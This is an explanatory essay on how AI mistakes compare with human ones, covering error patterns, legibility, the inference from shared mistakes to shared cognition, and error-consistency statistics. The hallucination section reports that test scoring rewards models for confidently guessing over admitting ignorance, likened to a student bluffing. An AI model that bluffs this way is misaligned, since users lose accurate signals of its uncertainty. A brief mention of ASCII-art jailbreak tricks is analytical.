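# Human-like mistakes and human-like cognition in AI systems

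## Error rate, error pattern and legibility

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a human-like mistake is one that many people would make on the same case. Researchers are interested in such mistakes for two reasons. Shared mistakes might be evidence that a machine works as people do, and familiar kinds of mistakes might be easier for people to catch. Counting right and wrong answers can't settle either point.

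Suppose System A and System B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, so both have an *error rate*, the share of cases a system gets wrong, of 20 per cent. System A fails the 20 questions that most people fail, and System B fails 20 that almost everyone gets right. Their *error patterns*, meaning which cases each system gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives, are therefore entirely different. System A's failures fall on questions with high *human difficulty*, the share of people who get a given case wrong, and System B's fall on questions with low human difficulty.

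How human-like a system's errors are depends on which wrong answers it gives as well as which cases it gets wrong. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a system that answers "Sydney" makes a human-like mistake. A system that answers "Vienna" misses the same question, but hardly anyone would make that mistake. The usual measure of overlap, *error consistency* (κ), covers only agreement on which cases two systems get right and wrong, corrected for chance.

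In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) created artificial advisers that made different kinds of mistakes. For each of three tasks, they asked about 100 people to judge 50 cases, such as whether a face belonged to someone over 21 or whether a defendant would reoffend. They then produced each adviser's answers by flipping some of the correct ones. One adviser erred only on the cases where people had erred most, and another only where people had done best. In one version, every adviser was right on 42 of the 50 cases, or 84 per cent, so their accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The adviser that erred where people did best offers more *complementarity*, the gain available when a person and a machine err on different cases, but only to a person who can tell whose answer to take.

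*Error presentation* is the wording, stated confidence, reasons or visible behaviour that accompanies a mistake. If System B began each doubtful answer with "I'm not sure", its error presentation would change but its error pattern would not. Error pattern and error presentation together make up *error style*.

Even the error rate is less reliable than it seems, because many systems answer the same question differently from run to run. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of twelve models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed outright on another run, so a single successful run would have placed them among the best.

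### What the systems learn from

A *language model* is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by choosing among them, one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing (*pretraining*) and then adjust its behaviour with further training (*post-training*). An *image classifier* takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label, such as "cat" or "lorry", on a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled pictures until the right label usually gets the highest score.

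Training on human data and training for correct answers can favor different answers. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including popular misconceptions. Training for correct answers rewards a model for matching a label or answer key, whether or not a person would have reached the answer the same way or had trouble with the same cases. Human labels don't remove this difference, because they usually record the agreed answer but not how often people get it wrong.

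A model trained on human writing can make mistakes that it did not copy from anyone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

### Capability and cognition

An observer can record a system's error pattern from outside, but must infer its *capability* (what it can do across a range of tasks and conditions) or its *cognition* (the internal processes that produce its answers, right and wrong) from that pattern.

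A puzzle that spread online shows how unreliable the inference is. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 similar questions, each with numbers that prompt a calculation and distract from an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Of the 12 models they tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight did so less than 30 per cent of the time. Yet the models could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the task, and Wu and colleagues therefore call the problem a failure of "elicitation, not competence".

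That is a good reason not to infer incapacity from one failure, but the researchers selected questions that a strong model had already failed, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday error rates. The re-questioning concerned cases where a model had identified the problem and gone along with it anyway, so it is weaker evidence about answers that never mention the problem. A mixed record like this fits what people call a *jagged frontier*, a capability profile in which a system fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard.

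*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested how seven models' preference between walking and driving to a car wash changed with the stated distance. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking under all six phrasings of the question. The paper also tested a trip to a coffee shop, which does not require bringing a car. In every model, the preference changed with distance along a curve of the same shape for both errands. When such a model correctly recommends driving to a distant car wash, it may therefore be responding to the distance rather than the need to bring the car. If so, the same process would produce both its correct answers and its mistakes.

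### Detecting, explaining and predicting a mistake

*Legibility* is how well an observer can detect a mistake, explain it and predict where the next one will occur. An observer who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others.

Kalai and his co-authors asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Each date is plausible, so a reader who sees only one of them and doesn't know his birthday has no way to notice the mistake.

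Explaining it is much easier. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model has no pattern to learn from. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Common tests then encourage guessing by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam.

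These errors are partly predictable. An observer who knows all this can expect errors on the birthdays of obscure people but cannot predict which date the model will give.

The car-wash mistake, by contrast, is easy to notice once somebody thinks about the car, and easy to predict for anyone who knows that the models tend to focus on distance. Other mistakes are hard both to notice and to predict. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes volunteers who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios. When one of them wrote of a "terrible headache", GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. That advice would sound sensible to most laypeople, but it could have killed the patient. Mahdi, one of the researchers, said nobody knows why subtle changes in the description altered the response so much.

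Explaining an error often depends on seeing what the system got right. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) compared people with programs, and with the language model GPT-4, on puzzles that ask for the rule behind a change in a coloured grid. Many human errors were near misses, in which the person had clearly grasped the idea but misapplied it, or careless mistakes, such as a grid one row too large. The machines' errors were harder to classify. The winning programs combined ready-made grid operations without using concepts, so their errors could not reflect a partial grasp of one.

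### Human-like is not the same as legible

A pocket calculator makes different errors from a person, and its limits are easy to predict. It doesn't get tired or distracted, which is why computers make no careless errors, as Ernest Davis points out in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*. But a ten-digit display can't show a twelve-digit product exactly, and on many cheap models, typing 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 instead of 14 because the machine adds before it multiplies. A user who has learned this once can predict every later case.

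A language model's arithmetic errors can be much less legible. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, recall that early models failed at additions as simple as 20 + 183. That pattern was legible: the models nearly always failed, so nobody relied on them. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people could reasonably start to treat them as calculators. Yet such a model could fail at "Add 3913 and 92", though it might succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Someone who assumes that a model can add four-digit numbers because it can add 50-digit ones is engaging in *human projection*, the assumption that what is hard, or similar, for people is also hard, or similar, for an AI system. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the example is no guide to how well current models do arithmetic, but the risk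 of projection is general.

Human-like mistakes can be illegible too. System A errs exactly where most people would, so an ordinary person checking its work without an answer key will often miss the mistake. System B's individual errors are easy to spot because almost everyone knows the right answer. However, System A's errors are probably easier to predict. A user can guess that System A will struggle where people struggle, but can't tell which easy questions System B will get wrong without finding a rule behind its errors. Likeness to people may well make the same system's errors easier to predict and harder to detect.

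Intuition is also a poor guide to which mistakes are human-like. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, writes that any human instinctively knows to drive to a car wash rather than walk. Yet in the test's control group of 10,000 people, only about 71.5 per cent chose driving. Some of the others may have clicked without reading, but nearly three in ten people still made what is treated as a textbook example of a mistake no person would make.

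### Schneier and Sanders on weird mistakes

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, is the best-known statement of the practical worry. It begins with safeguards that institutions have developed by learning how people go wrong, such as counting instruments after surgery and rotating casino dealers. Human mistakes, they write, come at the edges of someone's knowledge. They also cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make others. They become more frequent with fatigue and tend to come with admissions of ignorance.

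The essay argues that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness", rather than in how often they happen or how much harm they do. They seem to come at random times and don't cluster by topic, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The model is also equally confident when right and when wrong. In the terms above, the complaint about clustering concerns error pattern, and the one about confidence concerns presentation.

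The claim that errors cluster on items people find hard is too strong. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from three families on five kinds of task and found that correct answers became rarer as items got harder for people. But they found no level of difficulty at which the models were reliably correct. Models that solved very hard items still failed some very easy ones, and greater size and more post-training did not clearly improve performance on the easy ones.

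More recent errors cluster as well. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a February 2026 audit that put 2,100 questions about same-day news to six commercial chatbots. Many scored above 90 per cent, but the audit found a weakness concentrated in Hindi and a sharp drop in accuracy whenever a question's premise was slightly wrong. A user who knew about these clusters could be on guard, but experience with human mistakes would hardly have pointed to them. The essay's worry therefore still holds in a narrower form: machine errors have structure, but people's ordinary expectations are a poor guide to it.

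The point about confidence is better supported, at least for what the user sees. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided a question, while later ones much more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer. There may still be signs of doubt inside the system that a reader can't see from the answer alone. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* examined the probabilities that one model, Llama-2-70b, assigned to its answers, and found lower confidence on the kind of item that people also tend to get wrong.

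Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that rewording a question sways poll respondents as well as chatbots, and that some tricks for getting around a model's rules resemble the social engineering that works on humans. Other tricks would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols.

They make two proposals based on the difference. The first is to engineer language models that make more human-like mistakes. Developers already train models on people's ratings of their answers, and the essay suggests using similar methods to penalise less intelligible mistakes more heavily. The second is to build safeguards suited to the mistakes machines make. For example, a checker can ask a model the same question in ten slightly different wordings, which would soon exhaust a person's patience, and compare the replies. Three different birthdays for one man would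 reveal a mistake.

The proposal to change the models conflates two aims. Its stated goal is human-like mistakes, but the suggested penalty is for unintelligible ones. A mistake can be intelligible without being human-like, as with the calculator, and a human-like mistake can go unnoticed by its checker, as with System A. A developer would have to decide whether to reward human-like mistakes or intelligible ones.

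### Kahneman's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes as intelligent if a human questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a machine can make mistakes and still pass, as long as humans would make them too. It adds that deliberate mistakes might even help, since playing chess too well could reveal that the player is a program. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test requires normal human mistakes.

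Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize for his work on human judgement, said in Adams's interview *Daniel Kahneman* (2021) that an AI's mistake looks "completely foolish to humans, or almost evil". Later that year, in a conversation at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, he described a possible modern Turing test. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022), the machine could make the kinds of mistakes humans make, but would have to avoid those that people find funny or absurd.

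Kahneman's test doesn't require a machine to hide its strengths, whereas fast, exact arithmetic would expose a machine in Turing's game. Kahneman's test also sets no limit on the error rate. System A could pass it and System B would probably fail, even though their scores are identical.

Errors that seem absurd are probably ones that few humans make, but the two categories can differ because absurdity is an observer's reaction, while rarity is a fact about a population. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people may find an error absurd if most humans would not make it. However, some rare errors don't seem absurd, and some common ones do. Few people would misstate the date of Christmas by one day, yet a machine that did so would only look careless. Walking to the car wash seems ridiculous, even though thousands of people in the control group chose it. Kahneman also wondered whether there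 is a finite list of types of absurd mistake that researchers could eliminate one by one. If so, developers could target those mistakes without making the machine's other errors more human-like.

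## What a shared mistake can prove about shared cognition

A machine that makes a familiar mistake can seem to think in a familiar way. Written out, the argument runs:

1. People make mistake M because of process P.
2. The machine makes mistake M.
3. So the machine has process P.

Some people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, perhaps because they assume that a country's best-known city is its capital. A language model that answers "Sydney" might rely on a similar assumption, or it might only have picked up the answer from the many people who have written it. The model makes the same mistake as people either way, but it does so for a similar reason only in the first case.

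### The same behaviour from different processes

The argument also needs the premise that only P produces M. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find the same gap in research that compares people with neural networks, programs built from many simple connected units. Researchers often conclude that a network does what people do because its output correlates with human data. Guest and Martin argue that the field has grounds only for the converse, that if a network did what people do, its output would correlate with human data. Arguing backwards from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed it.

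Two mantelpiece clocks can look the same and show the same time even though one contains clockwork and the other a chip. Nobody could learn how the gears work by studying the chip. Philosophers call this *multiple realizability*, meaning that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The same applies to errors, since both clocks could be five minutes slow and still have different mechanisms.

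In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that converses by typing for up to an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would respond sensibly to anything.

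If the programmers copied Aunt Bertha's answers faithfully, their list would include her mistakes. The machine would get the same dates wrong as she does and match her on every question anyone might have asked, without any of the processes that produced her answers. So even a complete match in behaviour, mistakes included, does not logically guarantee a shared process.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. The reply and Block disagree about what intelligence requires, but on either view the machine works by looking up sentences, so we still can't infer a process from a mistake.

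Nobody could build Block's machine, though. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Very few of those sequences make sense, but the list would still be far too long to build. A real system that answers new questions must be doing something besides looking up whole conversations, although it may have memorised particular answers. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, but someone who wants to know how a real machine works has to ask how probable each explanation is.

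### Why wrong answers can reveal a process

Whether two systems share a process also depends on how finely we describe it. Guest and Martin note that brains and networks both transform their inputs in nonlinear ways, which is true but explains nothing. At the other extreme, a description that mentions living neurons excludes every silicon machine by definition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, therefore recommend comparing algorithms (the steps a system takes from question to answer), regardless of what carries them out.

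Schoolchildren's errors in arithmetic can reveal the steps they followed. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978) explained many wrong answers in subtraction as the correct execution of a faulty procedure, or "bug". One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another is to borrow ten when necessary but forget to reduce the next column by one.

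No column in 548 − 325 requires borrowing, so both of these pupils get 223, as does a pupil who subtracts correctly. On 542 − 389, the correct method gives 153, the smaller-from-larger bug gives 247 and the borrowing bug gives 263. The right answer to the first problem therefore doesn't show which of the three procedures a pupil used, while each of the wrong answers to the second points to a particular bug. A pupil could get 247 by accident, but would be very unlikely to then give the answers that the bug would produce on the next five problems.

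The best argument for learning about cognition from mistakes is that all sound methods lead to the same right answer, as do some unsound ones, while different faults often lead to different wrong answers. A clockwork clock, for example, loses time as its spring winds down, while many digital clocks reset to midnight after a power cut. Someone who could see only the clock faces would learn more about the mechanisms from these failures than from weeks of correct time.

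Some wrong answers are less informative because two bugs can produce the same answer to a problem. To tell which bug a student has, a teacher then needs another problem on which the bugs give different answers. A specific mistake is good evidence for a process when the process predicts it and it would be surprising otherwise.

### How much one shared mistake counts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns those conditions into numbers. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an investigator initially gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a machine shares process P with people. A machine that shares P would make mistake M with probability 0.8, and a machine that doesn't would make it with probability 0.05. If the machine makes the mistake, the probability that it shares P becomes

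(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

The investigator weighs the evidence by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the mistake under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 0.8 / 0.05, or 16.

Now suppose that the machine learned from human writing in which the mistake is common. Even without P, it would make the mistake with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, and the calculation becomes

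(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25.

The mistake raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 in the first case, but here it raises it only to 0.25. The table adds a case in which training makes the mistake equally likely with or without P, and shows what the investigator should conclude if the machine avoids the mistake.

| Probability of M if the process is shared | Probability of M otherwise | Probability of a shared process if the machine makes M | Probability of a shared process if it does not |
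|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Imitation weakens the evidence for a shared process because it gives the machine another way to make the same mistake. Some evidence remains as long as the mistake is more likely with the shared process than without it. Block gives an example of the extreme case, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant but is only copying each one's moves against the other. His good moves are no evidence of his skill because they are copied from someone else, as his blunders would be.

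Ten shared mistakes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the probability of shared cognition from 0.2 to about 0.8 if they were independent. But a machine that repeats one popular misconception from its training text will probably repeat others, so ten such mistakes can provide little more evidence than one. A single mistake on a problem that nobody has written about, such as a subtraction with new numbers or the past tense of an invented verb, may be stronger evidence.

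A machine can also learn the process itself from human text. If a language model learned the smaller-from-larger procedure from pupils' written work and applied it to new numbers, it would have that procedure as much as a child who learned it from a classmate. Imitation is an alternative to the shared-process explanation only when the model copies the answer without learning the steps.

Guest and Martin also complain that researchers count matches with people as successes and excuse mismatches, and the table's last column is relevant to this complaint. When tiny changes to a photograph of a panda cause an image classifier to label it a gibbon, researchers tend to say that the network needs a different design or different training, and rarely conclude that its earlier agreement with people was superficial. Yet if a match makes a shared process more probable, a mismatch must make it less probable,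 at least a little. A researcher who would have accepted either result as compatible with a shared process can't claim much support from the result they got.

Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who objected in 1988 that a single network could simulate results implying mutually exclusive psychological processes. If a model can be fitted to almost any human result, a good fit is weak evidence that it shares a process with people, because it would probably have fitted their results whatever process produced them.

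One could reply to Guest and Martin that science rarely proves anything by deduction, and that a successful prediction can support a theory without entailing it. They grant that the inferences in question are inductive, but say that putting an argument in terms of probability doesn't exempt it from their criticism. They seem right about the numbers above. The formula is sound, but the result of the first calculation depends mostly on the figure of 0.05, and an investigator needs a reason to think that other processes would produce the mistake so rarely.

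### The dispute over "goed"

The longest-running test of this inference concerns the English past tense. Young children often say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and later return to "went". Adults rarely say "goed", so children are unlikely to be copying it. Many linguists took the error as evidence that children had learned the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that contained no such rule. It connected features of a verb's sound to features of the sound of its past tense, and training adjusted the strength of each connection. They trained it on ten common verbs, eight irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. For a time the network got worse at irregular verbs it had already learned, tending towards forms like "comed".

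This seriously weakened the idea that only an explicit rule could produce such errors. In terms of the calculation, it raised the probability of the mistake without a rule. But it did not show that children lack the rule. Concluding from the shared error that children learn as the network does would have been the same inference in reverse, from machine to person.

The original argument had rested on one kind of error, and Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) by comparing patterns of errors. The network's performance declined when its training vocabulary suddenly went from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, and they argued that the speech children hear doesn't change that way when they start saying "goed". Some of the network's other errors were unlike anything a child says, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because the network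 received only a verb's sound, it also couldn't give different past tenses to verbs that sound alike, such as "ring" and "wring".

*Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), by Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues, develops an account in which people apply a rule to regular verbs and remember irregular ones individually. It suggests that a child who can't retrieve "went" in time falls back on the rule and says "goed". Such errors were rare, with a median of 2.5 per cent of children's irregular past-tense forms. That fits occasional lapses of memory better than a long period in which the rule displaces the irregular forms. A model therefore has to make the error as often as children do.

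Later networks removed many of the original's faults. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Cognitive Science* (2018), Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a network that processes a verb as a sequence of sounds. They argued that it resolved most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms, and reported that it treated invented verbs similarly to people. In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting points and found that its agreement with people on invented verbs varied from run to run. Even when they combined the runs, an older rule-based model fitted the human data better.

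The invented verbs were a better test than "goed" because neither people nor networks could have memorised the answers. If a present-day language model produced "goed", that would be weaker evidence than the same error from the 1986 network, which had never encountered the word. Language models learn from text that includes parents' anecdotes and linguistics papers quoting children's errors. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) traces the wider debate over whether neural networks can model higher cognition to the networks of the 1980s, and attributes its revival to what recent systems can do.

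### What an alien mistake proves about capability

People also draw conclusions from mistakes that hardly any person would make. They reason that someone with a certain capability wouldn't make such a mistake, so a machine that makes it must lack that capability. This inference is also inconclusive, because a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the capability.

Human errors can also look alike when the underlying knowledge differs. An adult who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" makes the same kind of error as a child who says "goed", but the adult knows the word "swam". The adult's slip is an example from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), which applies an old distinction from linguistics to machines. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Competence is narrower than capability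 because it concerns one underlying ability.

In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone takes this as evidence that babies know about gravity, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't. They may drop them because they have poor control of their hands.

Image classifiers can fail for similarly superficial reasons. One network labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would have called it a pattern, but "pattern" was not on the network's list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone restricted people to labels from the network's list, people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. So the network's answer seemed strange partly because it had to choose from a fixed list. But above-chance agreement is a weak standard, and it doesn't show that people and the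 network processed the image in the same way.

Firestone calls a comparison *species-fair* if it allows for such differences. Researchers can impose a machine's limits on people, as in the crossword case, or human limits on machines. Elsayed and colleagues did the latter by passing images through a model of the human retina before giving them to classifiers. To make the classifiers mistake a cat for a dog, they then had to alter the picture so much that people who saw it briefly also called it a dog. Sometimes people and machines need different test materials. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly. Networks showed no such collapse when tested on patches chosen to suit people, but they did when the patches were chosen to suit networks.

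In a related argument about language models, Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers have neglected two forms of *anthropocentric bias*, the unjustified use of human standards to judge a machine. One is *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a system that fails a test always lacks the competence the test is for. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which doesn't imply that a model "knows" things as a person does.

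The wording of a test can cause a model to fail it. Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, without asking it anything. The models often did better on the second measure. A model may therefore track grammar well but judge it badly when asked.

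Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. In one study, people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

Other failures come from too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal processing step before answering, as many times as its user chooses. In one test sentence, a person making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needed bigger jars because something didn't fit, and the model had to fill in what was too big. With the same knowledge, the model rated "jars" more likely after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, more likely after further repetitions.

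A faulty process can also interfere with a sound one. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A network could develop a general method and still fail on new sums because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its performance improved once training had removed the memorised answers. By examining the network's internal workings, the researchers could detect the general method before its answers to new sums improved.

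The other form of bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine that succeeds by an unfamiliar method doesn't really have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf compare a system that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition different from ours. The general method is evidence of competence at addition, however strange it looks, while the table is not, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. Block likewise imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work differently, and says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out his conversation machine because its processing is too limited, not merely because it differs from ours.

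Critics can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The car-wash question is an example, since nearly three in ten people in the control group chose to walk.

Correcting for these biases removes bad reasons to deny a capability but gives no reason to grant one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an article that calls its conclusion "straightforward" once readers make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases, but the conclusion still depends on those comparisons favouring the machine.

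### When a failure does count

Anyone determined to defend a machine can blame every failure on some auxiliary factor. That would repeat the habit Guest and Martin object to, counting successes and excusing failures. Millière and Rathkopf propose a causal test to prevent this. A failure is evidence about the system's competence at a task if it comes from the operations that produce its normal successes on that task, but little evidence if it comes from parts of the system that play no role in those successes.

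A dispute about analogies shows how hard the test can be to apply. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet used in the puzzles, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did poorly without a tool such as a counting program.

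Millière and Rathkopf think that the counting problem could explain the gap. This explanation is better than most excuses because it can be tested. A model given help with counting should do much better on the rearranged puzzles, and if it still fails, we should no longer blame the counting. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

Firestone's clearest example of a failure that indicates a lack of competence comes from animal research. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this failure was much better evidence that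 he lacked linguistic competence.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a system lacks a capability when a system with that capability would rarely fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack some capability, and that a system without it would fail the test with probability 0.9. If the test is awkward enough that a system with the capability would fail half the time, a failure lowers the probability that the capability is present from 0.5 to 0.36. If the investigator removes the obstacles, so that a capable system would fail one time in twenty, a failure lowers that probability from 0.5 to about 0.05.

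Firestone thought that some image networks had reached this point. Kim and colleagues trained nine of them to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine did little or no better than chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million examples. Human limitations couldn't explain the difference, since people did better. The answer format couldn't explain it either, since people and networks had the same two possible answers. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can manage similar tasks, so the test was not especially tailored to humans.

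Kim and colleagues went further and suggested that the failure revealed a fundamental limit of networks in which signals travel only forwards. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) dispute this kind of conclusion in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They point out that a mechanism can be sufficient for a visual reasoning task without being necessary, and argue that feedback, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, might not be necessary. The failure is good evidence about the networks that Kim and colleagues trained and how inefficiently those networks learned, but much weaker evidence about what every forward-only network could learn, let alone about present-day systems.

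Whether an obstacle is auxiliary also depends on which capability is in question. When a chatbot gives bad advice because a patient wrote "terrible headache" instead of a more clinical description, the failure may be only weak evidence about its medical knowledge. But it is strong evidence against the chatbot's ability to advise people without medical training, because they describe their symptoms in words like these.

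## Comparing human and machine mistakes item by item

A single mistake rarely shows how alike a person and a machine are. Researchers therefore give both the same items, often hundreds, and compare the answers one by one, because their answers can differ greatly even when their overall accuracy is similar.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared human players with the language model GPT-4o on 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz game in which players can buzz in before seeing the whole question. To imitate early buzzing, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the first quarter of each question. Players were right 41.6 per cent of the time on average and the model 44.2 per cent, but these similar totals do not show how much the two differed on some kinds of question. When the answer was a number, players were right 39.7 per cent of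 the time and the model 18.4 per cent. When the answer had no Wikipedia entry, the figures were 40.5 and 26.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because only the players could wait for the decisive words, which may matter most when the answer is a number.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy* (a different work from the medical evaluation of the same name), proposed error consistency as a measure of such differences. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers in psychology and medicine use to check how far two people agree when they rate the same cases, and applied it to right and wrong answers:

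κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both parties get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose a person and a machine each answer 80 of 100 items correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 items (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so expected agreement is 0.68. If they share 15 of their 20 errors, each is wrong alone on 5 items and both are right on 75. Observed agreement is then 0.90, and κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If they share only 4 errors, as chance would predict, κ is 0. If they share none, as with System A and System B, κ is −0.25 even though their accuracy is identical.

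*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers an intuitive way to read these numbers. Imagined copying explains the agreement between two equally accurate parties: one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some items and answers independently on the rest. κ is the share of items it would have to copy to produce the agreement between them. A machine would get a κ of 0.69 by copying a person on 69 per cent of items, though a κ of 0.69 doesn't imply that it copied any.

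### How accuracy limits the measure

The formula corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but accuracy still limits how high κ can go. Suppose the machine improves to 95 per cent accuracy while the person stays at 80, and all 5 of the machine's errors are among the 20 items the person gets wrong. Expected agreement is 0.77 and observed agreement is 0.85, so κ is only about 0.35, the highest value possible at these accuracies.

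| Machine's accuracy (person's: 80%) | Errors in common | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 15 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.09 |

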